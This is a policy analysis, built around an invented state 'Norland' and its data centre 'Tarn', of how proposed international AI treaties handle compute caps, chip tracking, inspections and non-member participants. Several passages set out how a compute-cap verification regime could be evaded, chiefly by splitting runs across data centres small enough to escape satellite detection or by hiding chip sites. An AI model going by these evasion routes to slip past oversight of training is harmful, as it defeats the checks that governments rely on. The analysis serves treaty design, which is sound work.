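About 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of that size. In the test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A data centre a tenth of that size has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They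 also do not rule out that a state could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Ownership records cover more chips than satellites do. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Many of these probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide, but a million chips at Tarn's speed could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days.

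Because a training run can be split across data centres, inspectors can't ignore a site just because it is too small for a whole run. Scher and Thiergart give the example of replacing one data centre of 100,000 H100s with 20 of 5,000 each. Each of the 20 would draw about 6 megawatts, below the size at which the satellite test worked. Google has already trained Gemini models across more than one data centre, though with very fast connections between them. Scher and Thiergart expect the method to become practical over slower connections too, at a price that a determined state could afford. The connection limits in the table would then offer less protection.

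Better algorithms add to the problem. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that efficiency triples each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

For these reasons they would track chips from the factory onwards and use searches for secret buildings as a supplement. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips, whereas there are tens of thousands of data centres, and more than 80 percent of the electricity that data centres use goes to other kinds of computing. A chip that inspectors have tracked since it was made remains on record even if its owner moves it to a small site. The main gap is chips sold before tracking began, for which the members would depend heavily on what owners and their governments choose to reveal.

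### What Norland can do without a legal duty

A voluntary chip register is useful even if incomplete. If Norland lists 80 percent of the chips in its large data centres, the members can concentrate on the other 20 percent. Outside researchers can often find a chip's owner but not its location, so Norland would be supplying the information that is hardest to get elsewhere. The members could compare the register's total with the sales records of chipmakers on their own territory. If Norland stopped updating the register, the old entries would remain a starting point for years.

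**Declaring data centres and runs.** If Tarn declares its 29-day run in advance, the members get at least a month's warning, even though they can't forbid it. They could use the time to ask for safety tests or to prepare their hospitals and banks for new kinds of cyberattack. Baker and colleagues think this may be the lasting purpose of verification, since any fixed limit loses its effect over time. But if declarations are voluntary, members can't tell a missing one from a quarter with nothing to declare. Norland could reduce this problem by having Tarn file a statement every week, even when it plans no large run.

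**Hosting inspectors.** Norland could copy the nuclear-weapon states' voluntary offers and let inspectors check Tarn's declarations about selected sites. The inspectors could also test methods that nobody has tried on a very large data centre. Baker and colleagues call for such pilot programmes and mention a small one in which Britain's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined on confidential safety tests. An early trial at Tarn might be more useful to the members than one in their own, smaller data centres.

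Whistleblowing is harder to arrange through a voluntary commitment. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees regularly visit an office the inspectors control, so that nobody stands out by going. Norland could organise these visits voluntarily. But an engineer who risks prosecution for revealing trade secrets will want protection in Norland's law, which a letter to ten foreign governments doesn't provide.

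**Reporting incidents.** Tarn could tell the members if chips go missing or if a customer appears to be preparing a forbidden run. The second kind of report would help the members enforce their own rules, because a company from one of the ten member states could rent Tarn's chips and its home state might not otherwise find out. If the members' laws also covered their companies' training runs abroad, one report from Tarn could be enough to open a case.

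Norland and Tarn can help define the threshold by giving technical advice, and they can count compute the same way the members do. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so the total depends on whether those repeats are counted. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. At the same ratio, a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by one method is 1.2 × 10²⁶ by the other, and only the second figure is above the limit. The definition of an AI chip needs the same care. Scher and Thiergart take theirs from US export controls, which the government has already had to revise as chips changed.

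### Where one unbound holder is enough

Unlike a register, a training cap doesn't become steadily more useful with each state that joins. If the ten members keep every run below 10²⁶ FLOP and Tarn completes one run above it, the cap has slowed the members' own developers but failed at its main purpose. Norland could cause the same failure without training anything itself because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a state that hosts large-scale compute could rent it to someone else.

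Norland might keep a voluntary promise to respect the cap, but a breach would be much harder to undo than a late report or a refused inspection. Members can still use a late report, and an inspector who was turned away in March can come back in June. Once Tarn has finished training a model, though, somebody can copy its files, and to undo that the members would have to be sure that every copy was gone. They therefore need to be able to act within the 29 days.

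A legal duty would help, since the members could then demand that Norland stop the run and take countermeasures if it refused. But some authority inside Norland would still need the legal power to order the chips shut down. Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence about monitored data centres depends on shutdown being available as a last resort, and they leave law and sovereignty out of their analysis. Their conclusion therefore doesn't carry over to a site where inspectors may watch but the host still controls whether the chips are shut down.

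Norland could still agree to some steps before a shutdown. For unclear cases, Baker and colleagues describe a sequence that starts with a request for clarification and moves on to a closer inspection of the suspicious site. In an extreme case, the inspectors could demand a pause while they investigate. A non-binding participant could accept the questions and inspections fairly easily, but the pause would be more expensive. At $2 an hour for each H100, a price from one of their calculations, leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would waste about $67 million. A large developer could pay that, but it might care more about losing two weeks to a rival.

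The members might one day be able to enforce the cap through the chips. If they made the chips, they could sell Norland only chips that stop working unless an authority regularly renews their licence. Norland's consent would then matter less. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the secure processors that could do this are two to five years away. Baker and colleagues warn that whoever controls the licences could abuse them, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Chips that Norland already owns would keep working without a licence unless it agreed to have them modified.

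**Export control** also fails if one important supplier stays out, although the number of states that must take part varies along the supply chain. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, so a strict Dutch rule would cover all new ones. The fast memory in AI chips comes from three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. If either country kept selling freely, a buyer refused by the other could buy there instead. Even if Norland makes no chips, it could weaken the controls by reselling chips it has bought.

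Tarn's 100,000 chips are about half a percent of the world's 20.2 million. A control that kept 99 percent of the world's chips from forbidden buyers would still let through enough for two data centres of that size.

Norland's international promise on chips could be voluntary, as in the Missile Technology Control Regime, provided that its domestic law imposes a real ban on its exporters. China's missile pledges did much less to stop companies that its government didn't control. Norland's ban would also have to cover remote access, because customers can rent its chips over the internet without importing them. Even then, Norland could repeal the law. Scher and Thiergart see no easy way to protect shared export controls from a country that later decides to break them.

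### How to divide the tasks

The table assumes that Norland joins as a non-binding participant and that the ten members accept the cap in law.

| Task | What Norland or Tarn can do voluntarily | What has to be binding, and on whom | State of the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the threshold | Give technical advice; count FLOP as the members do | The members' own threshold and counting rules | Usable now, but definitions need regular revision |
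| Count and locate chips | Keep a register; allow physical counts | Registration by owners in member states | Registers and counts feasible within a year; small hidden sites remain hard to find |
| Declare data centres and runs | File weekly statements and give notice before large runs | Advance declaration by developers in member states | Needs no new technology |
| Check declarations | Host inspectors; test new methods | Access for inspectors in member states; legal protection for whistleblowers everywhere | Inspections and interviews possible soon; technical checks need years of development |
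| Report incidents | Report missing chips and suspicious customers | Little, though members can require reports from their own companies | Needs no new technology |
| Keep runs below the cap | Promise restraint, which leaves the cap exposed to a single breach | The cap, on every state that hosts enough chips for a forbidden run | Depends on all the checks above |
| Stop a forbidden run | Answer questions and accept extra inspections | Power to order a shutdown, under the law of the state where the chips are | Cutting power works now; remote licensing is years away |
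| Control chip exports | Make a political commitment to apply the members' list | National export laws in every important supplier and reseller state | Tracking new chips is feasible while few companies make them |

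## How do proposed AI treaties deal with those who do not join?

A participant like Norland could keep a chip register, announce large runs and host inspectors without accepting a legal duty. Researchers who draft AI treaties have mostly not provided for this. Five prominent proposals all divide states into those that accept the rules and those that don't, and none appears to include a formal class of unbound participants. In at least one case, the drafters left it out because they don't think voluntary monitoring would convince anyone.

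### A halt led by the United States and China

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains fifteen draft articles and a commentary. The articles would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The halt would last until researchers knew how to proceed safely, which might take decades.

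Members would accept four main duties:

- They forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³.
- They report runs above 10²² FLOP in advance, with the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing.
- Within 120 days they move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored sites.
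- They stop research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is one hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP in the invented treaty, and between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. Tarn's 100,000 chips would need 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only about seven hours to reach 10²⁴. Members could hardly detect such a run, protest and agree on a response in one working day. With a limit this low, they have to know beforehand what every large data centre is being used for, or keep the chips from reaching those data centres.

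Any state could join the agreement, but the United States and China would run it. They would be the only initial members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that adjusts the thresholds. The Council could also amend the treaty by itself, overriding the default rule that an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. Ordinary members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote on amendments. The agreement would have two tiers of members, both legally bound by the treaty and its amendments.

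### What outsiders would face

In a reply to critics who ask what happens if some countries stay out, MIRI first offers inducements to join. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their costs. Members could also keep their chips, under supervision.

Outsiders would lose access to most of the supply chain. Under the draft, members normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. Sales of other advanced chips, including those in phones and laptops, need authorisation. MIRI proposes adding import bans on AI services developed in non-member countries, so that firms there couldn't undercut members' firms by skipping safety work. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member states over the internet, although Scher and colleagues note that the coalition could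 cut off this access too.

If a non-member seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members would impose sanctions and visa bans, freeze assets and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, Article XII lets a member sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy them by military action. A member can act alone if it has credible evidence, but it must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has ended. The Council reviews whether the action is necessary and proportionate.

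Members promise not to treat such an attack as aggression. Norland would have made no such promise, and a treaty can't take away a third state's rights without its consent. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers have long disputed how far it allows a state to strike first.

The definitions create a problem for a state that wants to help without joining, because they count any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's purpose. If Norland voluntarily reports that Tarn is about to train a customer service model with 10²⁵ FLOP, then on a straightforward reading it has given the members evidence for action against Tarn's data centre, so a cautious government in Norland's position would report nothing.

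### Taiwan and the voluntary stages

The commentary makes one exception to the division between members and outsiders, for Taiwan. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims it as its territory and would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan instead declare that it considers itself bound by the agreement's principles and admit inspectors. Their model is Taiwan's position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The government in Taipei signed and ratified that treaty, but most states stopped treating it as a party after it lost China's seat at the UN in 1971. It still considers itself bound and accepts inspections of its nuclear plants under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

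This arrangement resembles adherence to the missile regime, but declaring oneself "bound" is more than a political promise and might itself create a legal duty. The articles contain no clause for such an arrangement. If Taiwan counted as a non-member, members would normally have to refuse it the lithography machines that its chip factories need. If it counted as part of a member state, the treaty would seem to endorse China's claim. The drafters would need to add a third status to the text to make their suggestion work.

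In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe how governments might reach the full agreement in stages, though they present this path as hypothetical and don't recommend it. It would temporarily leave more room for unbound states. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels, report to each other annually on their most consequential systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs. Other countries could voluntarily disclose how many large data centres and models they had.

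Norland could do all of this without a treaty. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 looks like a small part of the second stage. But once the limits became law, Norland would have to sign or lose its supply of chips. The appendix doesn't mention a continuing role for states that made disclosures and then declined to join.

Scher and colleagues don't rely on voluntary monitoring because, they argue, some chip owners would refuse it and those who accepted wouldn't trust each other. China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. This is a good argument against replacing mandatory monitoring with voluntary monitoring, but a weaker one against accepting voluntary information from a state that has already refused to join, since the alternative is less information.

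### Would the largest states join, and would threats work?

The United States and China, the two leading countries, could each reasonably wait for the other to stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to stop.

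MIRI's *Summary* of the draft replies that many policies lack political support until a crisis or near miss suddenly creates it. This is true of some policies, but the *Summary* does not estimate how likely such a change is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether states would accept the monitoring that such an agreement needs. It compares plans for an international AI monopoly with the 1946 American proposals to put dangerous atomic work under an international authority, and finds some of the same obstacles. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 plan, partly because it would have had to accept inspections while the United States still had the bomb. A country behind in AI could object for the same reason if the leading country kept its existing models.

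Holdouts would also make membership less attractive, and MIRI lists several ways this could happen. Researchers could take their expertise to countries without restrictions. Members' companies would face cheaper competitors and lobby their governments to stay out. Monitoring non-members would cost money, and this burden would fall most heavily on small states while the coalition was new. A member might also secretly move forbidden research to a non-member.

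MIRI argues that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker" if the coalition controls chip production and the large data centres. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider that can't replace them would fall behind. So few companies make up the chip supply chain that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could cut off nearly anyone else.

The argument works for a country with few chips, but MIRI itself calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join. In the invented case, Norland has 70 percent of the large data centres. Waiting for those to wear out would take years, whereas Tarn needs seven hours to cross the limit. For Norland, the draft provides for trade inducements, then sanctions, then force.

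Members that use force could also lose the cooperation they already had. The commentary cites the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for protective action. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA within weeks, and inspectors lost access to the bombed sites. A state that expected air strikes would have a reason to spread its chips over small sites, which are the hardest to find.

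Scher and colleagues want the treaty text to mention force openly because a clear threat deters better than a vague one, and because written conditions for its use make abuse less likely. They also say that precedents show only that governments can take such measures, not that the measures will succeed. They acknowledge that North Korea kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The case for force therefore rests mostly on their estimate of the danger. Someone who believes there is a 10 percent chance of human extinction may be willing to risk a broken inspection regime, but a government that thinks the danger is much smaller probably won't be.

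### Pressure from states without frontier developers

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have proposed an agreement that could start without the United States or China. Its first members would be middle powers, states that can't compete in the race to superintelligence but would have to live with the result. Without such an agreement, the organisations argue, a middle power can only ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty.

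The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. The European Union and India together would just pass both tests, with roughly 21 percent of output at market exchange rates and 23 percent of the population. The six states that first signed the Paris Call have around 7 percent of output and less than 2 percent of the population, so the population test would be much harder for them.

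The proposal has no training threshold of its own. Members would push everyone to accept a separate verification framework, and the proposal suggests using Articles IV to IX of the text by Scher and colleagues. Those articles ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require chips to be monitored and restrict research.

Members would limit exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. They would also agree in advance on red lines for dangerous research. If a state outside the verification framework crossed one, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls and targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

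As more states joined, staying out would become more disadvantageous. The drafters hope that a superpower would eventually see joining as a way to weaken its rival, and that the last holdout would then have little choice but to join. This is the least certain part of the plan. A superpower that joined would have to give up its own programme under the verification framework, so joining would weaken its rival only if the coalition could stop the rival's programme too.

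The United States could try to break up the coalition by pressuring its members separately. It might offer one country tariff relief and threaten to cut off another's chip supply, giving each a reason to leave before the others. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* gives examples of how quickly American decisions can affect other countries. In June 2026 an export-control directive required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. US rules also cover some chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology, so the United States would have some control over a coalition's ability to use that equipment as leverage.

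The drafters tried to address retaliation by having all members impose each penalty together, so that no single country would stand out as a target. Washington could still single one out. When a critic pointed this out, one of the drafters called it a good point and said they hadn't had time to address it in the first version. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, and thought the coalition would hold only if its leaders were deeply convinced of the danger, including the danger that one superpower would dominate their countries. Heavy penalties might keep a government from leaving, but they would also make it more hesitant to join.

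Leicht makes a broader objection in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He sees no way the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy, because the issue is polarised, defiance would be an easy domestic victory, and Washington sees control over AI development as strategically essential. He says the proposal is honest about what it would take, which he describes as middle powers threatening to sabotage a former ally's critical digital infrastructure. Many of those countries also depend on the United States for defence, so they would be risking much more than their AI supply.

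The plan's economic pressure could also come too late. If American or Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence was two to five years away, they might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. The drafters agree that economic pressure would work best early, and say they included stronger measures for this reason. One of them thinks sanctions could at least slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers prepared a military deterrent. By then the agreement would have become a military alliance against the United States and China, even though it was meant to win their cooperation.

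The proposal has no category for unbound participants. A non-member that did not cross the red lines would face only the basic trade restrictions rather than isolation, but it would have no role. However, because the coalition is separate from the verification framework, Norland might accept inspections under the framework while refusing to join embargoes against others. If the framework were a treaty, Norland would still have a legal duty, but a narrower one than the coalition's members have.

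### Chips or market access in exchange for regulation

Two other proposals base a state's treatment on whether it regulates its developers well, and neither includes military force. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement applies the idea of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to advanced chips. Each state would regulate frontier developers through rules that depend on training compute, and an International AI Agency would certify those rules. States without certified rules couldn't import advanced chips.

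A country that wants to build its first large data centre would have a strong reason to seek certification, but Norland already has its data centres. Scher and colleagues similarly criticise plans that monitor only newly made chips, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total. An import ban on Norland would slow Tarn's growth but leave its 100,000 chips running.

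*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes trade restrictions on uncertified states. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for oversight and certify jurisdictions (states and their legal systems) rather than individual companies or models. Participating states would ban imports from uncertified jurisdictions if AI was used to make them. They could also withhold specialised chips and other inputs, and a state might have to adopt both restrictions to be certified itself. The plan covers only civilian AI.

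Certifying states instead of companies would change companies' incentives. Under the EU AI Act, a company can keep its European customers by complying on its own, whatever its home country's law says. Under jurisdictional certification, it could follow every safety rule and still lose its customers because its home country hadn't adopted the rules as law. It would then have a reason to lobby its government for regulation, though lobbying against the import ban abroad might be cheaper.

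The ban would be hard to apply because a customs officer can't tell from a finished car whether engineers used AI to design it, write its software or plan its production. A rule covering all goods made with the help of AI could eventually cover most of a country's exports. A narrower rule for AI services and products with built-in models would be easier to enforce, but would put less pressure on a state whose economy depended on other things.

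An uncertified state could also challenge the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In an earlier dispute, the United States had banned shrimp from countries that it hadn't certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, because it was too rigid and treated countries differently. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that recognised other countries' programmes if they were comparably effective. The United States relied on an exception for conserving natural resources, so treaty members would need a different justification for AI, probably security or the protection of life. The rulings suggest that members should judge a state's rules by what they achieve rather than require identical laws.

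Certification is the easiest of the five designs to open to unbound participants. The organisation could inspect Norland's rules and certify them even if Norland had not ratified the treaty, much as parties to the Montreal Protocol can trade with a non-party that proves it complies. Trager and colleagues take the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, as one of their models. Its recommendations aren't a treaty, and it has only about 40 members, but it and its regional partners assess some 200 jurisdictions. A state with weak controls can end up on a public list that makes foreign banks wary of doing business there. Under a similar arrangement for AI, Norland would have no legal duty to regulate Tarn but would face consequences if it didn't.

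### A pause that depends on the risk

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers whose models exceeded a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and corporate governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

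Exceeding the threshold would trigger scrutiny, as under the EU AI Act, but the institutes could then stop the work. A country with a strong AI industry would give up less than under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, since its developers could continue as long as they passed the audits. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty combines measures that governments could adopt immediately with a structure they could change as research advances.

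Its success depends on auditors recognising danger in time. Scher and colleagues reject waiting and pausing later because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. Once such a model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it or trains the next one, and more chips will have spread in the meantime. Auditors could reduce this problem by testing a model repeatedly during training, though a test can miss an ability that appears only when someone uses the model differently.

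Scholefield and colleagues' summary of the treaty mentions neither penalties for outsiders nor a class of unbound participants. The network of institutes would be a natural place for such participants because governments created the existing network without a treaty. An institute in Norland could share test methods and take part in joint audits without its government joining the treaty. But foreign auditors could only recommend pausing Tarn unless Norland's law provided the power to order a pause.

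### How much redrafting would Norland's role need?

| Proposal | Compute threshold | How states join | What outsiders face | Unbound participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China halt (Scher and colleagues) | Approval above 10²² FLOP; ban above 10²⁴ | Sign under a council led by the United States and China | No chips; sanctions; force as a last resort | None in the articles; suggested for Taiwan; voluntary early stages |
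| Middle-power agreement | None of its own; relies on a separate framework | Sign; takes effect at 20 percent of world output and population | Trade restrictions, rising to isolation and, in extreme cases, force | None |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Set in domestic regulation | Adopt rules that an international agency certifies | No imports of advanced chips | None apparent; the agency could certify non-members |
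| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) | Left to the organisation's standards | Meet the standards for oversight | Import bans; possibly no chips | None apparent; easiest to add |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Triggers audits and possible pauses | Accept the audits and the power to pause | No penalties in the summary | None in the summary; possible through safety institutes |

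The US–China draft would need the most changes. It would have to define a participant and specify which reports and inspections earn that status. It would also need a rule barring members from using a participant's own reports to justify an attack, or Norland would have little reason to send any. The ban on chip sales would need an exception, perhaps one that let participants replace worn-out chips at inspected sites but not add new ones. That exception would weaken the treaty's main incentive to join, because Scher and colleagues intend access to chips as a reward for membership.

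## Do unbound participants strengthen or weaken an agreement?

If the members let Norland buy replacement chips without accepting the cap, they could bring most of the world's large data centres into their reporting system, but they would lose one way of persuading Norland to join. Political scientists and economists have studied similar choices for three decades, mostly in trade and environmental policy. Their models don't deal with compute, but they help explain why a state would keep to an agreement that nobody can force it to obey.

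### Wide agreements and deep ones

An agreement may attract many members because it asks little of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, suspect that states mostly sign treaties they will find easy to keep. They were replying to scholars who had found that states usually comply with treaties even when enforcement is weak, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. They compare this to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and makes no more mistakes than before, because it now plays easier music. They measure a treaty's depth by how much it makes states change what they would have done without it.

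In the model, two countries with tariffs of 100 percent agree to lower them. Each gains if both comply, but gains more if it alone cheats, and the temptation to cheat grows quickly as the agreed cut gets larger. The other country can punish cheating only by suspending the deal. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to protect a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent suspension can't protect a cut of more than about 37 percent.

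From 1954 to 1978, governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were at least three times the legal limit. Rules negotiated in 1978 instead required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and let ports detain ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. Enforcement was probably only part of the reason, since ballast tanks are also far easier to inspect than discharges in mid-ocean. In a later set of environmental agreements, deeper agreements tended to have more enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74.

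If deep agreements need strong enforcement, their founders might do better to leave out reluctant states. Downs and colleagues raised this possibility in 1996 but said they didn't know whether adding members made agreements shallower. It does in the model they published in 1998, because members vote on a single policy for everyone and each reluctant member pulls the result towards a weaker policy. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates this with eleven states, ranked from most to least ambitious. By majority vote, all eleven would choose the sixth state's preferred policy, while the five most ambitious states on their own would choose the third's.

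Gilligan shows that the trade-off disappears if members can have different duties. In his example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution if left alone, and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four cuts the total to about 3.5. If the fifth joins on easier terms that allow it 1.34 units, the total falls to about 2.2. The first four also cut more than they would if the fifth stayed out, because the fifth is cutting its emissions too.

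The example supports easier terms for Norland, as long as those terms still change what Norland does. The fifth state has to cut its pollution by a third, whereas a participant that only attends meetings changes nothing. Gilligan also assumes that if any invited state refuses, no treaty takes effect in that round of bargaining. He acknowledges that without this assumption, the fifth state would prefer to stay out and benefit from the others' cuts.

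Studies have found mixed evidence of a trade-off between the depth of an agreement and the number of participants. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) compared more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* Treaties with more specific obligations had fewer participants, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not reduce participation, and offers of assistance increased it. Expert ratings of regional economic organisations show no relationship between the number of members and the depth of cooperation. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that the trade-off affects the first trade agreement among a large group, when preferences differ most, and expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. By this argument, a first compute treaty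 among many countries would face the trade-off.

Separate terms also take effort to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* argues that a single deal for all states wastes incentives because it ignores differences in how burdensome compliance is, while tailored deals multiply the work of negotiation. The ten members could write one special letter for Norland, but if forty other states each wanted their own, standard terms for participants would be more practical.

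### Why states leave agreements that benefit everyone

No authority above states can enforce an environmental treaty, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member can gain by leaving and no outsider can gain by joining. Barrett (1994) found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that when many countries share the resource, such agreements can do little better than no cooperation at all.

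An invented example with ten identical countries shows why. Each unit of pollution cut is worth 1 to every country, and cutting x units costs the country that does it x²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because any further cut would cost it more than it gained. Members of a coalition count the benefits to all members, so each country in a coalition of four cuts 4 units.

| Members | Cut by each member | Value to each member of staying | Value to one member of leaving |
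|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

With all ten countries in the coalition, each gets a net benefit of 50, compared with 9.5 if there is no agreement. But one country could leave and get 81.5, because the other nine would still cut 9 units each. Members keep leaving until three remain, which reduces the world's total cut from 100 units to 16.

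The size of a stable coalition depends on the problem. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) found that for some problems even three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation, while for others 200 are not. A compute cap differs from the pollution example because one large breach can defeat it. If Norland stays out and lets Tarn train whatever it likes, the restraint of the other ten won't keep Norland safe. That gives it a reason to cooperate, but only if it thinks the danger is serious. A government that doubts the danger would see the members' restraint mainly as a commercial opportunity.

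### Climate clubs

Members can also make it expensive to stay out. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposes that a group of countries agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from countries outside the group. He tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of the world economy with 15 regions. The main results were:

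| Carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if all join | Tariff on outsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any price tested | 9–72% | None | No region joins |
| $25 | 18% | 2–3% | All or nearly all regions join |
| $50 | 36% | 5% | The club achieves over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Up to 10% | Many regions stay out even at the highest tariff |

Nordhaus estimates how joining would affect the United States at a price of $25, assuming that all other high-income countries join. Joining leaves it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out if there are no tariffs, but $44.1 billion better off with a 4 percent tariff. As a member, it avoids tariffs on its own exports and profits from the ones it charges, because a large buyer that imposes a small tariff can push down the prices foreign sellers receive. Members therefore gain by punishing outsiders, whereas most sanctions also hurt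 the countries that impose them.

The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the price, while the cost of being an outsider stays the same. The ten members would face a similar problem with a compute cap. A threat to withhold test results might persuade Norland to announce its training runs, but it is much less likely to persuade Norland to give up the most valuable ones.

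Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and that governments would first amend trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. Retaliation would be a serious risk with a country as powerful as Norland. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) uses a newer model with many industries and global supply chains, and its estimate is less favorable. It finds that a club could achieve between 33 and 68 percent of the best possible cut in emissions, depending on whether the European Union starts it alone, with the United States, or with both the United States and China. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour calculate that carbon border taxes that don't depend on membership achieve only 3.4 percent of what full cooperation could.

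These are simulations, and the climate club that the G7 governments founded in 2022 doesn't test the idea because it has no tariff on outsiders. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions are a closer test, though its members also offered money to poorer countries.

*Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) models a climate club with a second tier of countries that don't join. These countries avoid the club's tariffs if they charge at least a set fraction of the first tier's average carbon price. With the United States and the European Union in the first tier and the fraction set at 43 percent, the world achieves 32 percent of the efficient cut in emissions, compared with 9 percent under an ordinary club of the same two members and 7 percent without cooperation. The draft corrects an earlier calibration error, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

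Iverson's second tier resembles non-binding participation because its countries have no treaty duty but are still held to a standard. The tier is effective because the standard requires real cuts and first-tier countries can punish those that miss it. Norland's letter of participation would need a similar standard and threat of punishment to have a similar effect, but the ten members may lack the economic weight to punish a country that falls short.

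### Would a participant follow the rules?

A non-binding participant can take part and follow the rules, take part and secretly break them, or stay out. The calculation below adapts a model of AI developers who face fines. In the original, a higher fine deters cheating but also makes developers less willing to join, because regulators sometimes fine an honest developer by mistake. The members can't fine Norland, so in the adapted version the penalty is the loss of the benefits of taking part. It uses six quantities:

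- B is the value of those benefits, such as chips, test results and a seat at meetings.
- C is the cost of following the rules.
- G is the extra gain from secretly breaking them.
- H is the cost of hiding the breach.
- p is the chance that a participant that breaks the rules loses its benefits.
- q is the chance that an honest participant loses them by mistake.

The value of each choice is then:

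following the rules = B − C − qB

breaking them = B + G − H − pB

staying out = 0

Following the rules is worth more than breaking them when:

B > (C + G − H) ÷ (p − q)

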